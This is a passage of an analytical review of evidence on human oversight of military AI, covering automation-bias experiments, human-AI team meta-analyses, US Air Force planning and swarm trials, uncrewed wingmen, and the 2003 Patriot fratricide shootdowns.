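Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, but people have good reason to reconsider an answer they are unsure of when a competent partner disagrees. Participants rated their confidence in their first answers at about 55 out of 100, and those who changed their answers had been less sure than those who did not. Their mistake was to assume that the robot was competent. In the second experiment, participants rated its ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, although nobody had told them how often either was right. The result therefore applies best to people who cannot check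 a machine's answer and do not learn afterwards whether it was correct.

Participants were also less willing to change a first answer of "civilian" than one of "enemy", so bad advice to hold fire may be more persuasive than bad advice to kill, although participants often switched in both directions.

### Identifying aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran a much larger study of what kind of person relies on AI, surveying about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst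 and could change their answer.

People who knew least about AI had a 20 per cent chance of switching after AI advice, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. The measure of background combined quiz answers, experience with software and how much people had heard about AI. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

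Half the advice was correct, however, so a switch was not necessarily a mistake. The curve shows how much people relied on the AI, but not whether they did so wisely. Its upper end is also based on few people, because only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly. Some better evidence that knowledge helps comes from respondents who had done poorly in practice. As their AI background increased, the share of their consequential switches that corrected an error, rather than creating one, rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent.

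Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough to check the advice.

Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice less than half as often as the civilians did, in 3.9 per cent of rounds compared with 9.0 per cent. Those are percentages of all rounds, including those in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the estimates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

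Military education may explain the gap, as the study suggests, but the groups also differed in other ways. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while civilians got 52 per cent, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have more reason to take advice. The adjusted estimates account for practice scores, sex, age and AI background, which weakens this objection but does not remove it. The civilians also came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, before chatbots were widely used.

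The study's other main result is less secure. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that aversion is far more common than automation bias. The published counts do not seem to support this. The cadets' percentages are calculated from 516 rounds, close to the number in which they received any AI advice, correct or not (236 cadets × 5 easier rounds × 4 AI conditions out of 9 ≈ 524). About 260 of those rounds would have had correct advice, so the 229 reported rejections would be nearly nine in ten of them.

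But cadets were fairly good at the task, so correct advice must often have matched the answer they had already given. The study counts advice as followed only when a person switches answers, so it appears to count cadets who were right from the start, and whose answer the AI confirmed, as having rejected good advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they trust themselves, not because they distrust AI, but the problem with the measure looks larger than that. The experiment is useful evidence of how often people follow wrong advice, but provides little evidence of how often they reject good advice.

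### Evidence of distrust

Stronger evidence of under-trust comes from Israel. For *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a real AI targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially where a strike would cause high collateral damage.

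*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from an AI system. Giving participants more detailed information closed the gap. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

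With its large military sample and realistic interface, this study is the best available evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically prefer a machine's advice to a person's. But it measures something different from Holbrook's experiments. Someone can approve fewer targets from an AI than from a human analyst and still approve most of the AI's wrong ones. To learn how many errors reviewers catch, researchers would have to plant known errors among the targets and count how many are rejected. The finding is also in tension with press reports of very short approval times in Gaza, where reviewers faced very different pressures from people taking a survey.

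Trainee officers in Australia ignored the machine's advice altogether. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 of them in 2024 for *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds through the sight of a simulated remote gun and decided whether to shoot a person who approached or walked past friendly troops. Some clips had correct labels imitating the output of object-recognition software, some had incorrect labels, and some had none.

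Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the trainees' decisions. That is reassuring about incorrect labels, but correct ones did not measurably help either, even though the trainees needed help. In one set of clips, they were much less likely to decide correctly when the person carried a camera instead of a rifle, so they must sometimes have shot people who posed no threat.

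Dobos and colleagues had told participants that the labels might be wrong, which may have led them to disregard all the labels. The trainees could also see the person, whereas Holbrook's participants were relying on their memory of a photograph they had seen briefly. People seem to rely on a machine when their own evidence is poor and to ignore it when they trust what they see. That would be sensible if people were more accurate when they felt more confident, but the clips with the camera suggest that they aren't always. The study with the trainees also had only 81 participants, so it could have missed moderate effects.

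Distrusting a machine can also be dangerous. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who are told to keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from American aircraft carriers, because the flight computer sets the correct angle and manual correction makes a crash more likely.

Cadets may nonetheless listen to a machine on questions of value, where they have no visual evidence to go on. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months in a simulated command centre with either a robot or a human adviser. They then faced a fictional war in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians', choosing among five options. Sacrificing every soldier to save every civilian would kill about 6 million people, and sacrificing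 every civilian to save every soldier would kill about 4 million.

After receiving written advice to minimise total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser and 10 of the 21 with a human adviser changed their answer. The adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answer again. About half of the 30 ended with their original answer.

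The dilemma has no agreed answer, so these changes can't be called errors. Some cadets might also have changed their minds only because the researchers asked again, and the study had no group without advice to show how many did. Still, answers moved on average towards the first recommendation, and the robot was about as persuasive as the person. If real commanders respond the same way, whoever writes the software's recommendations has some influence over how those commanders weigh civilian lives.

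### Pairs against the better partner alone

Results differ between individual experiments, so it helps to combine them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The tasks were mostly civilian.

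Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary. Human-machine pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.64, a medium to large gain) but worse than whichever partner was better alone (g = −0.23, a small loss). On average, leaving the task to the stronger partner would have produced better results.

The result depends heavily on who is stronger. Where people outperformed the AI, pairs beat both partners (g = 0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, adding a person lowered performance (g = −0.54). One set of experiments in the review shows the pattern with the same design and an equally accurate AI:

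| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the machine is wrong. People who are bad at the task cannot tell, so they overrule good advice and accept bad advice. As in the example of the 1,000 vehicles, the better the software becomes, the more likely a human decision-maker is to reduce accuracy. This is awkward for anyone who defends human approval on grounds of accuracy alone.

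In war, though, the severity of errors matters as well as the average score, which can count a missed lorry and a dead family as one error each. A reviewer who makes more mistakes overall may still be worth having if those mistakes are mild and the ones prevented are grave. The meta-analysis covers only what the original researchers chose to measure, and they seldom had reason to measure severity.

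Most of those experiments predate the spread of language models. The same team's October 2026 update in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers only generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. It pools 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.35).

The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the authors checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. Even so, two largely separate bodies of research point to the same result, so the weakness is unlikely to have been due to older software.

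The update also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. Few of the earlier experiments divided the work this way. In more than 95 per cent of the systems they tested, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Military target approval works the same way. Software could instead search the imagery while an analyst investigates who is in the building, so that the person contributes something the machine has not already done. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these comparisons do not establish cause, and nobody has tested such a division in targeting.

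### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to warn people that the machine makes mistakes. Holbrook's robot gave this warning, and most participants still deferred to it when it disagreed with them. The Australian trainees received a similar warning and ignored the labels, whether right or wrong. A general warning does not help people tell good advice from bad, so at most it can make them more suspicious of all the machine's advice.

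Another common proposal is to have people form their own view before they see the machine's. This is one kind of "cognitive forcing", which aims to make people think instead of reacting. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment in which it reduced over-reliance on AI in planning healthy meals, and they suggest trying it for lethal decisions. But their own participants still over-relied on the robot, even though they had unlimited time to think and chose an answer before it spoke. There was no comparison group that heard the robot first, so answering first may still have helped a little.

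Explaining an AI's advice has had mixed results. The 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations did not significantly affect how well pairs performed. In the 2026 update, people gained more from generative AI when its answers came with explanations, although other features of those experiments may account for this. In the Israeli study, more information made personnel as willing to approve the AI's targets as a human analyst's. The added information counters distrust, but it reduces wrong strikes only if it also helps people reject bad targets. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations can increase misplaced trust if simplistic or hard to follow, and that prompting people to verify the answer independently works better. Explanations of flagged targets also don't show what the software failed to flag.

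Developers can also tell users how confident the system is or how well it has been tested. Displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. In the aircraft experiments, some respondents read that their adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" and others that testing was still under way. West Point cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 against 4.6 per cent of rounds), while the matched civilians switched about equally often in either case (11.7 against 11.4 per cent).

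Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. An army would want this response if the description were true, but in the experiment the advice was right or wrong at random whichever description came with it. The cadets were trusting a claim about testing that they could not check, and a supplier's exaggerated claim would presumably persuade them just as well.

Training is the most promising remedy for commission errors, but the evidence for it is indirect. None of these studies randomly assigned soldiers to a course on automation bias and then counted their errors. Kahn argues that armed forces are well placed to try this, since they control how their people train and which equipment they use. Delegates to the UN talks have also put measures against automation bias into their draft text. But procedure can undo training if standing orders require crews to trust a system more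 than its accuracy warrants, as practice with the Patriot missile system did in 2003. A crew member who judges the system's accuracy correctly then has little room to object.

Time pressure and workload probably make people more likely to defer to a machine's advice, though these experiments give only weak evidence of this. Respondents in the nine-country survey were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answers on AI advice in the harder rounds. Those rounds had both tighter time limits and more hidden features, so the increase can't be attributed to time pressure alone. Neither this survey nor Holbrook's simulation gave people a second task to do at the same time, as staff in an operations room normally have.

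Omission errors are the larger gap in the evidence. Participants in the aircraft experiments could not commit them, because they named the aircraft before any advice arrived and had no chance to change their answer if none did. Participants in Holbrook's simulation could not commit them either, because the robot gave an opinion every time. Workload ought to matter most for omissions, since finding what a machine has missed means searching everything it did not flag. A warning, an explanation or a confidence score attached to a recommendation cannot help when there is no recommendation. Independent searches of a sample of the unflagged material could help, but they would require some of the labour that the software was meant to save.

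### From volunteers to a chain of command

Nearly everyone in these studies was a volunteer, and many were students or cadets around 20 years old. No lives depended on their decisions. West Point cadets received bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of their course mark, and typically finished in 12 minutes. The low stakes could bias the results in either direction, since real stakes might make people more careful or more anxious to share the decision with a machine.

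The advice in the aircraft experiments was also unrealistically inaccurate. It was wrong about half the time, and no armed force would knowingly field such a system. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Someone who has seen a system get 500 cases right may well stop checking its advice. Experiments with frequent errors could therefore understate how much people defer to a good system, and a 12-minute survey is too short for such a habit to form.

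The missing chain of command may matter even more. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* argues that a commander whose own judgement proves wrong may look negligent or reckless, while one who followed the AI can claim to have used the most advanced tool available. That gives a cautious officer a reason to accept advice even while doubting it. An anonymous survey removes this incentive, so the low rate of deference among West Point cadets might rise once they take up their first posting. The argument is plausible, but the article does not test it, and commanders who answer for civilian deaths also have a reason to be careful. Researchers could test it by telling some participants that a superior will review every decision to overrule the machine.

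### What officers, cadets and the public say

Survey researchers ask people about AI instead of watching them use it. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate many future generals and admirals. In a conjoint design, officers judged descriptions of AI systems whose features varied at random, so Lushenko could estimate how much each feature affected their trust. He defined trust as a decision to use a technology in the belief that it will perform reliably.

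The officers trusted AI more in strategic decisions when its purpose was non-lethal, when it was precise, and when a human kept some control over it. International oversight also increased their trust. They weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission. Lushenko concludes that the results contradict claims that service members defer to machines uncritically. The results show that officers are selective about which AI they trust in the abstract, but they don't show whether the same officers would notice an error in a target list.

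Answers also depend on which attitude the researcher asks about. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments with a representative sample of Americans that varied how much autonomy a system had. The experiments separately measured support for the use of force, trust in the system, and how much people blamed a drone operator when a mistake killed civilians. A person could support an autonomous weapon because it spares soldiers' lives while doubting that it works, or trust it and still want someone punished when it fails.

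In the nine-country aircraft survey, about 46 per cent of respondents agreed that "artificial intelligence, on balance, is more accurate than humans", 73 per cent saw many beneficial uses for it, and 43 per cent called it dangerous. Many people must have held both of the last two views. The statements were general and none mentioned weapons, so respondents might have been thinking of a phone or a film, and their answers are weak evidence about support for autonomous weapons.

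More West Point cadets than matched civilians found AI exciting, and more also thought it dangerous. When asked whether AI is more accurate than humans, cadets who disagreed outnumbered those who agreed by 7 percentage points, while civilians who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 points.

Kahn and colleagues found no significant relationship between people's attitudes to AI and whether they followed its wrong advice, which gives little reason to think that the cadets' scepticism protected them. In the full survey of 9,000, people who trusted AI more tended to switch more often. Attitudes therefore seem to be somewhat related to how often people take a machine's advice, but they do not reliably predict who will follow wrong advice.

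## Military trials: one person working with many machines

Armed forces also run their own tests of human-machine teams, using trained operators and tasks closer to real military work than those in the laboratory studies. The best-documented trials are American and cover strike planning, swarms of small robots, and uncrewed jets that fly with crewed fighters.

### Planning strikes with software

In 2025 the US Air Force began a series of two-week experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Most participants were battle managers, who direct aircraft and match weapons to targets. They worked through simulated problems in Las Vegas with and without new software, which companies and a military team wrote during the event. Each of the first three rounds covered one step in planning. In May 2026 a larger round called MASH combined the three steps.

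| Round | People alone | Software, or people using it | Quality of the plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | No figure given | Seven times faster | No more mistakes than people |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | "On par" with people, but some unworkable |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | 48% workable from people, 97% from the best tool |
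| MASH, May 2026 | 1 task in 50 to 60 minutes | 5 or 6 tasks in the same time | No figure given |

All these figures come from the Air Force. The official summary of the first round, Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025), contains no numbers. The sevenfold claim appears in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

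In the second round, the software chose weapons for targets that someone had already identified. Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team running the experiments, gave reporters the figures in the table. Breaking Defense used them to calculate that the software produced plans 400 times faster. The wait for a set of plans fell by a smaller factor of 120, from 960 seconds to 8.

Some of the software's plans would not have worked. In TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a tool that might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. An officer in a hurry could easily miss a mistake like that. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left developers little time to build in checks, and said that for the foreseeable future a human would have to confirm that plans were workable.

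The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes the software's accuracy in the same round as "on par with human performance". Both accounts can be true if people's plans also failed often, as the third round suggests they did.

A useful measure of speed would include the time an officer needs to find a valid plan. In one case in the second round, 70 per cent of a tool's recommendations were valid. Suppose, for illustration, that an officer needs two minutes to check each plan. On average, the officer will check 1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.4 plans to find a valid one, which takes about three minutes. That is about five times faster than 16 minutes, rather than 120 times, and it assumes that the officer spots every error.

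Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At a minute per solution, one officer would need more than 100 hours to review one tool's output. In practice officers would look at only a few solutions, so the software's ranking would largely determine which ones they consider.

In the third round, personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain had to produce fuller plans, including support such as refuelling and jamming. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account by Henley, reports that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were workable, compared with 48 per cent of people's. But this compares the best of several tools with typical human performance.

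The task also put people at a disadvantage. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the experiments, described the conditions in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). Most participants had trained for air operations, but they faced problems such as protecting a disabled Navy ship. They had to absorb about 20 pages of unfamiliar documents, and the organisers deliberately put them under stress. The company that made the best tool had reworked the same documents into a form its software could use. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

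The simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff announced closed airfields and delays manually. This is another reason the 97 per cent figure is weak evidence that developers had fixed the kind of mistake Claude described.

It also measures the software's plans before anyone has accepted or rejected them. The published results do not include how many faulty plans people caught, which matters most for judging human approval, especially since laboratory studies found that people often worsen the results of a machine that outperforms them.

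MASH linked three tools in a chain. The first recommended what could be done about a target, the second ranked the available weapons, and the third built a plan around the choice. In Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Captain Adam Sochia says his team needed up to an hour for one task "a week ago" and could now do five or six in that time. The team had also had a week to practise, so the software may not explain the whole gain. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports that analysts were still working on the data.

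Chaining the tools also combines their errors. If three tools are each right 97 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the whole chain is right about 91 per cent of the time (0.97³). If each tool is right 90 per cent of the time, the figure falls to about 73 per cent. An officer who sees only the finished plan may not be able to tell which step went wrong.

Another DASH round, which the Air Force described in September 2026, again compared runs with and without software. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that the organisers changed the rules of engagement during the scenarios, but gives no performance figures.

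With the software, battle managers no longer had to work out combinations of weapons and targets by hand or reject the weak ones individually. The developers and the people who prepared the data decided beforehand which factors mattered, such as cloud cover. Battle managers still judged the plans, and commanders kept the authority to order an attack. Ohlund wants software to prepare a "menu of decisions" for whichever commander has that authority. That commander can reject every option but may never learn which ones the software left out.

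### Swarms

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested much larger teams in a programme called OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), which held six field exercises at US Army sites built to resemble towns. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied two swarm commanders during the last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and concluded that one person can supervise such a swarm.

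The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town and the vehicles in it. The commander used a menu to choose a "tactic", such as watching a building from outside or exploring its interior. Software could then pick suitable vehicles nearby, which found their own routes and tried to clear any blockages themselves. Adams, quoted by Oregon State University, compared the commander to an American football quarterback, who selects a play and makes small adjustments.

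Commanding robots in groups helps explain how one person could run so many. The fan-out formula assumes that each robot needs separate attention. If one command can send ten drones to search a building, the limit applies more to the number of groups than to the number of drones.

The figure of 100 includes simulated vehicles, which the team added to the 81 to 93 real ones it had on the main days of data collection. On 16 November, for example, one commander launched 74 real vehicles in the first 35 minutes, many of them more than once. After 30 simulated vehicles joined, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles. The team fielded its largest number of real vehicles, 140, in a session that two commanders shared.

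To estimate workload, Adams and colleagues fitted the commanders with a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture. A microphone recorded speech, and a meter measured noise in the room. Neural networks converted the readings into scores for mental, physical, listening and speaking work, which the researchers combined every five seconds. An eye tracker would not fit with the headset, so visual work was an average taken from a model of an earlier laboratory task. The researchers then put the total on a scale of 0 to 100:

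overall workload = 100 × (measured components + modelled components) ÷ 70.4

Here 70.4 is the highest total in the earlier model. Adams and colleagues counted a score of 60 or more as overload.

Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1 per cent) reached the overload threshold. Each estimate covered five seconds, so overload totalled about half an hour out of 17 hours. The longest continuous period of overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds.

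Overload was much more common at some times than others. On 16 November, the commander spent 35 minutes trying to keep as many vehicles moving as possible while visitors watched, and 70 of 432 estimates (16 per cent) were above the overload threshold. The longest period of overload came the next day, when the mobile network kept failing and the commander struggled to issue commands. The team had just switched to only 30 simulated vehicles, so swarm size was not the main problem.

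The estimates are rough. The score for visual work was a fixed average, so it could not rise when the commander had the most to look at, even though one of the two commanders rated visual work as the largest part of the job. The method could also overestimate physical effort, because stress raises the heart rate too. The noise meter kept failing, and the researchers replaced bad readings with random values based on the good ones.

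One commander afterwards described feeling "red lined" when the software could not be trusted to choose vehicles. On one occasion, real and simulated drones were mixed together in the staging area, and the commander had to pick out and launch only the simulated ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew nearby. The commander could control vehicles individually, but this was hardest to sustain when a mistake could have hurt someone.

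The exercise also made targets unusually easy to identify. Printed square codes stood for enemies, civilians and bombs. A vehicle read a code, looked it up in a table and made any response the table required. Vehicles "neutralised" enemies through a short-range radio link. The results therefore don't show whether a swarm can distinguish a fighter from a civilian, or whether its commander would notice if it failed.

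Under this arrangement, people no longer chose routes and often did not choose which vehicle did a job. They made some decisions in advance, by writing the mission plan and the table of responses. The commander still decided when to begin each phase and which buildings to search, and could stop vehicles or call them back.

A swarm commander also depends on other people. At Fort Campbell, colleagues changed batteries, watched for safety problems and ran the software that relayed commands. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team, which divided its work among five roles. Its swarm commander set objectives and changed the plan but did not command the swarm directly.

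### Dogfights and robot wingmen

In air combat, the first task software took over was flying the aircraft. In August 2020 DARPA held the final of AlphaDogfight, a contest between AI pilots in simulated F-16 fighters. The winning program, from a small company, Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0. The simulator gave the program exact information about its opponent's position, which a real fighter's sensors could not guarantee. The program also made head-on gun attacks that Air Force training rules forbid because of the risk of collision.

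Real flights followed in the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software can fly it. DARPA announced in April 2024 that the aircraft had made 21 test flights since December 2022, including dogfights against a crewed F-16. DARPA did not publish who won. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A and could take control, but did not need to during the dogfights.

During these fights the software made the second-to-second manoeuvring decisions that a pilot would normally make. Engineers had set safety limits beforehand, and the safety pilot could still end the fight. That pilot was well placed to intervene because they were in the aircraft, did not depend on a radio link, and had no other aircraft to fly. But people who can switch off an AI may not use that power well. In another DARPA test, according to TWZ, a pilot turned off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would put him in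 danger.

The Air Force is now buying uncrewed jets to fly with its fighters, a version of the loyal wingman idea that it calls collaborative combat aircraft (CCA). In June 2026 it chose General Atomics and Anduril to build the first ones, while software suppliers were still competing (Mehta and Marrow, 2026, *Air Force picks General Atomics, Anduril to build first CCA drone wingmen*). It also awarded contracts for the "mission autonomy" software (D'Urso, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*). This software works out how to carry out a task, so an update could change how much a wingman decides without visibly changing the aircraft.

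The pilot of the crewed fighter is supposed to assign tasks and let the drone wingman fly itself. In October 2025, Anduril's YFQ-44A made its first flight without anyone steering it by stick and throttle, according to the company. The same month, an F-22 pilot used a cockpit tablet to command an MQ-20, an older General Atomics drone, in flight. Before take-off, people have to decide, at least in outline, where a wingman may go and what it does if it loses contact.

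A test in Australia shows how people can keep the decision to fire, and that the person who authorises a wingman's shots need not be the pilot flying beside it. In December 2025 Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, another uncrewed wingman, shot down a target drone with a missile. By Boeing's account, a crewed fighter tracked the target and shared the data, and the MQ-28 adjusted its own position. It fired after an operator aboard a separate radar aircraft gave permission.

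The 2023 version of US Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a pilot to approve every shot. Air Force officials still describe a person in that role. In *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026), Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey refers to someone "responsible for making lethal decisions about where to point, what to shoot".

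Cropsey worries that this person will have too much to take in. On 1 December 2026, he said that a "massive cognitive load" was already overwhelming operators, and that the choice has to feel largely intuitive to someone in the middle of a battle. The Air Force would therefore use software to condense data from many sensors. That should save time, but it makes the pilot's approval depend more on what the software selects.

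There is little public evidence yet of how well one pilot can work with many machines. By September 2026 the YFQ-44A had flown alongside F-35s, but *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s* (Newdick, 2026) reports that Anduril was still working towards a true demonstration of teaming. The Air Force had thus put the aircraft into production before that demonstration. It was also considering the next generation, and *Up to six designs could move ahead in Air Force’s next* (Novelly, 2026) reports that as many as six designs could go forward. Aviation Week's *U.S. Air Force Prepares To Put Its CCAs To The Test* describes plans to test the first aircraft in an exercise called Emerald Flag. Counts of wrong approvals and missed warnings from such exercises would be more useful than further proof that the jets can fly in formation.

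### From trials to war

Enemies change their behaviour when they learn how a system works. An opponent who knew how planning software ranked targets could build decoys to mislead it, and one who knew what a swarm was looking for could hide it. The printed codes in OFFSET could not adapt in this way. Ohlund says that DASH now draws on game theory and gives crews ambiguous problems, which is a step towards simulating a thinking opponent. The Air Force has not published results that show how the software performs under these conditions.

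Trials also tend to assume that communications work. Adams and colleagues designed their system for a commander with reliable, fast data links. Although no enemy was jamming those links, network faults kept nearly all the real vehicles on the ground for the first hour and a half of one session. The DASH tools ran on unclassified substitutes for military networks, with operators and developers in the same building. At MASH, the developers sat directly behind the operators and could change the software when the operators complained.

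Participants' experience can make human-machine teams look better or worse in trials. Both OFFSET commanders had helped develop the system over four years and used its interface for several hours a week, so a newly trained soldier would probably do worse. In the third DASH round, a more experienced staff might have narrowed the gap with the software.

Most of the results come from organisations that want the technology to succeed. DARPA paid for the swarm that Adams and her colleagues helped build and then evaluated. Air Force public affairs staff wrote most of the official DASH accounts, and many of the caveats came out when reporters questioned officers. This makes missing details more important, though it is no reason to dismiss the figures. Henley does not explain who judged the plans in the third round or how many people took part. The swarm study is easier to assess because Adams and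 colleagues describe their failed sensors and substitute data in detail.

Even an honest and realistic trial may be too short to reveal a rare failure. Suppose an aircraft completes 21 similar, independent flights without a failure. An aircraft with a 13 per cent failure rate would still have about a 5 per cent chance of doing this, because 0.87²¹ ≈ 0.05. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 flights without a failure.

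## Accident investigations: automated air defence since 1988

Years of service among friendly and civilian aircraft can expose rare failures that short trials miss. Military investigators have sometimes reconstructed, almost second by second, the decisions of air-defence crews who shot down the wrong aircraft while supervising weapons that can fire automatically.

### Patriot's automatic mode

The US Army's Patriot system shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. An operator must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

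In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, thinks automatic fire made sense for Safeguard because people would accept very high risks in a nuclear war. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there are many more aircraft to confuse with missiles.

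At first the Army told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for people to handle each step. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft during that war. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning about the human side of automation, but he could not persuade the developers of the system and its training to be more cautious.

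### A British Tornado, March 2003

On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry.

The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The software had classified the Tornado as one based on its flight path as it began to descend. The classification criteria were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and the board thought they should have been much narrower, based on the known threat from Iraq.

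The crew then used identification friend or foe (IFF), a system that sends an aircraft a radio signal and waits for a coded reply, but received no reply. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used, though the Tornado could not have replied in that mode either if its IFF equipment had no power.

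The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if it had really been a missile, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

The crew could have held fire and had a little time, but they lacked the outside information they needed to doubt the symbol. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. US Central Command's own investigation found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

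### An American F/A-18, April 2003

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before any shot. Hawley says batteries stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. This in effect put a human back in the loop, because the system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Ding (2024) explains in *Machine Failing* that when Patriot radars worked close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile trajectories, or "ghost tracks". The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare for a shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired.

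The missile was a PAC-3, which destroys its target by hitting it and uses its own seeker for the final approach. The seeker found no ballistic missile and instead found an F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The missile killed him. Hawley doubts the launch crew knew for certain they had engaged an aircraft.

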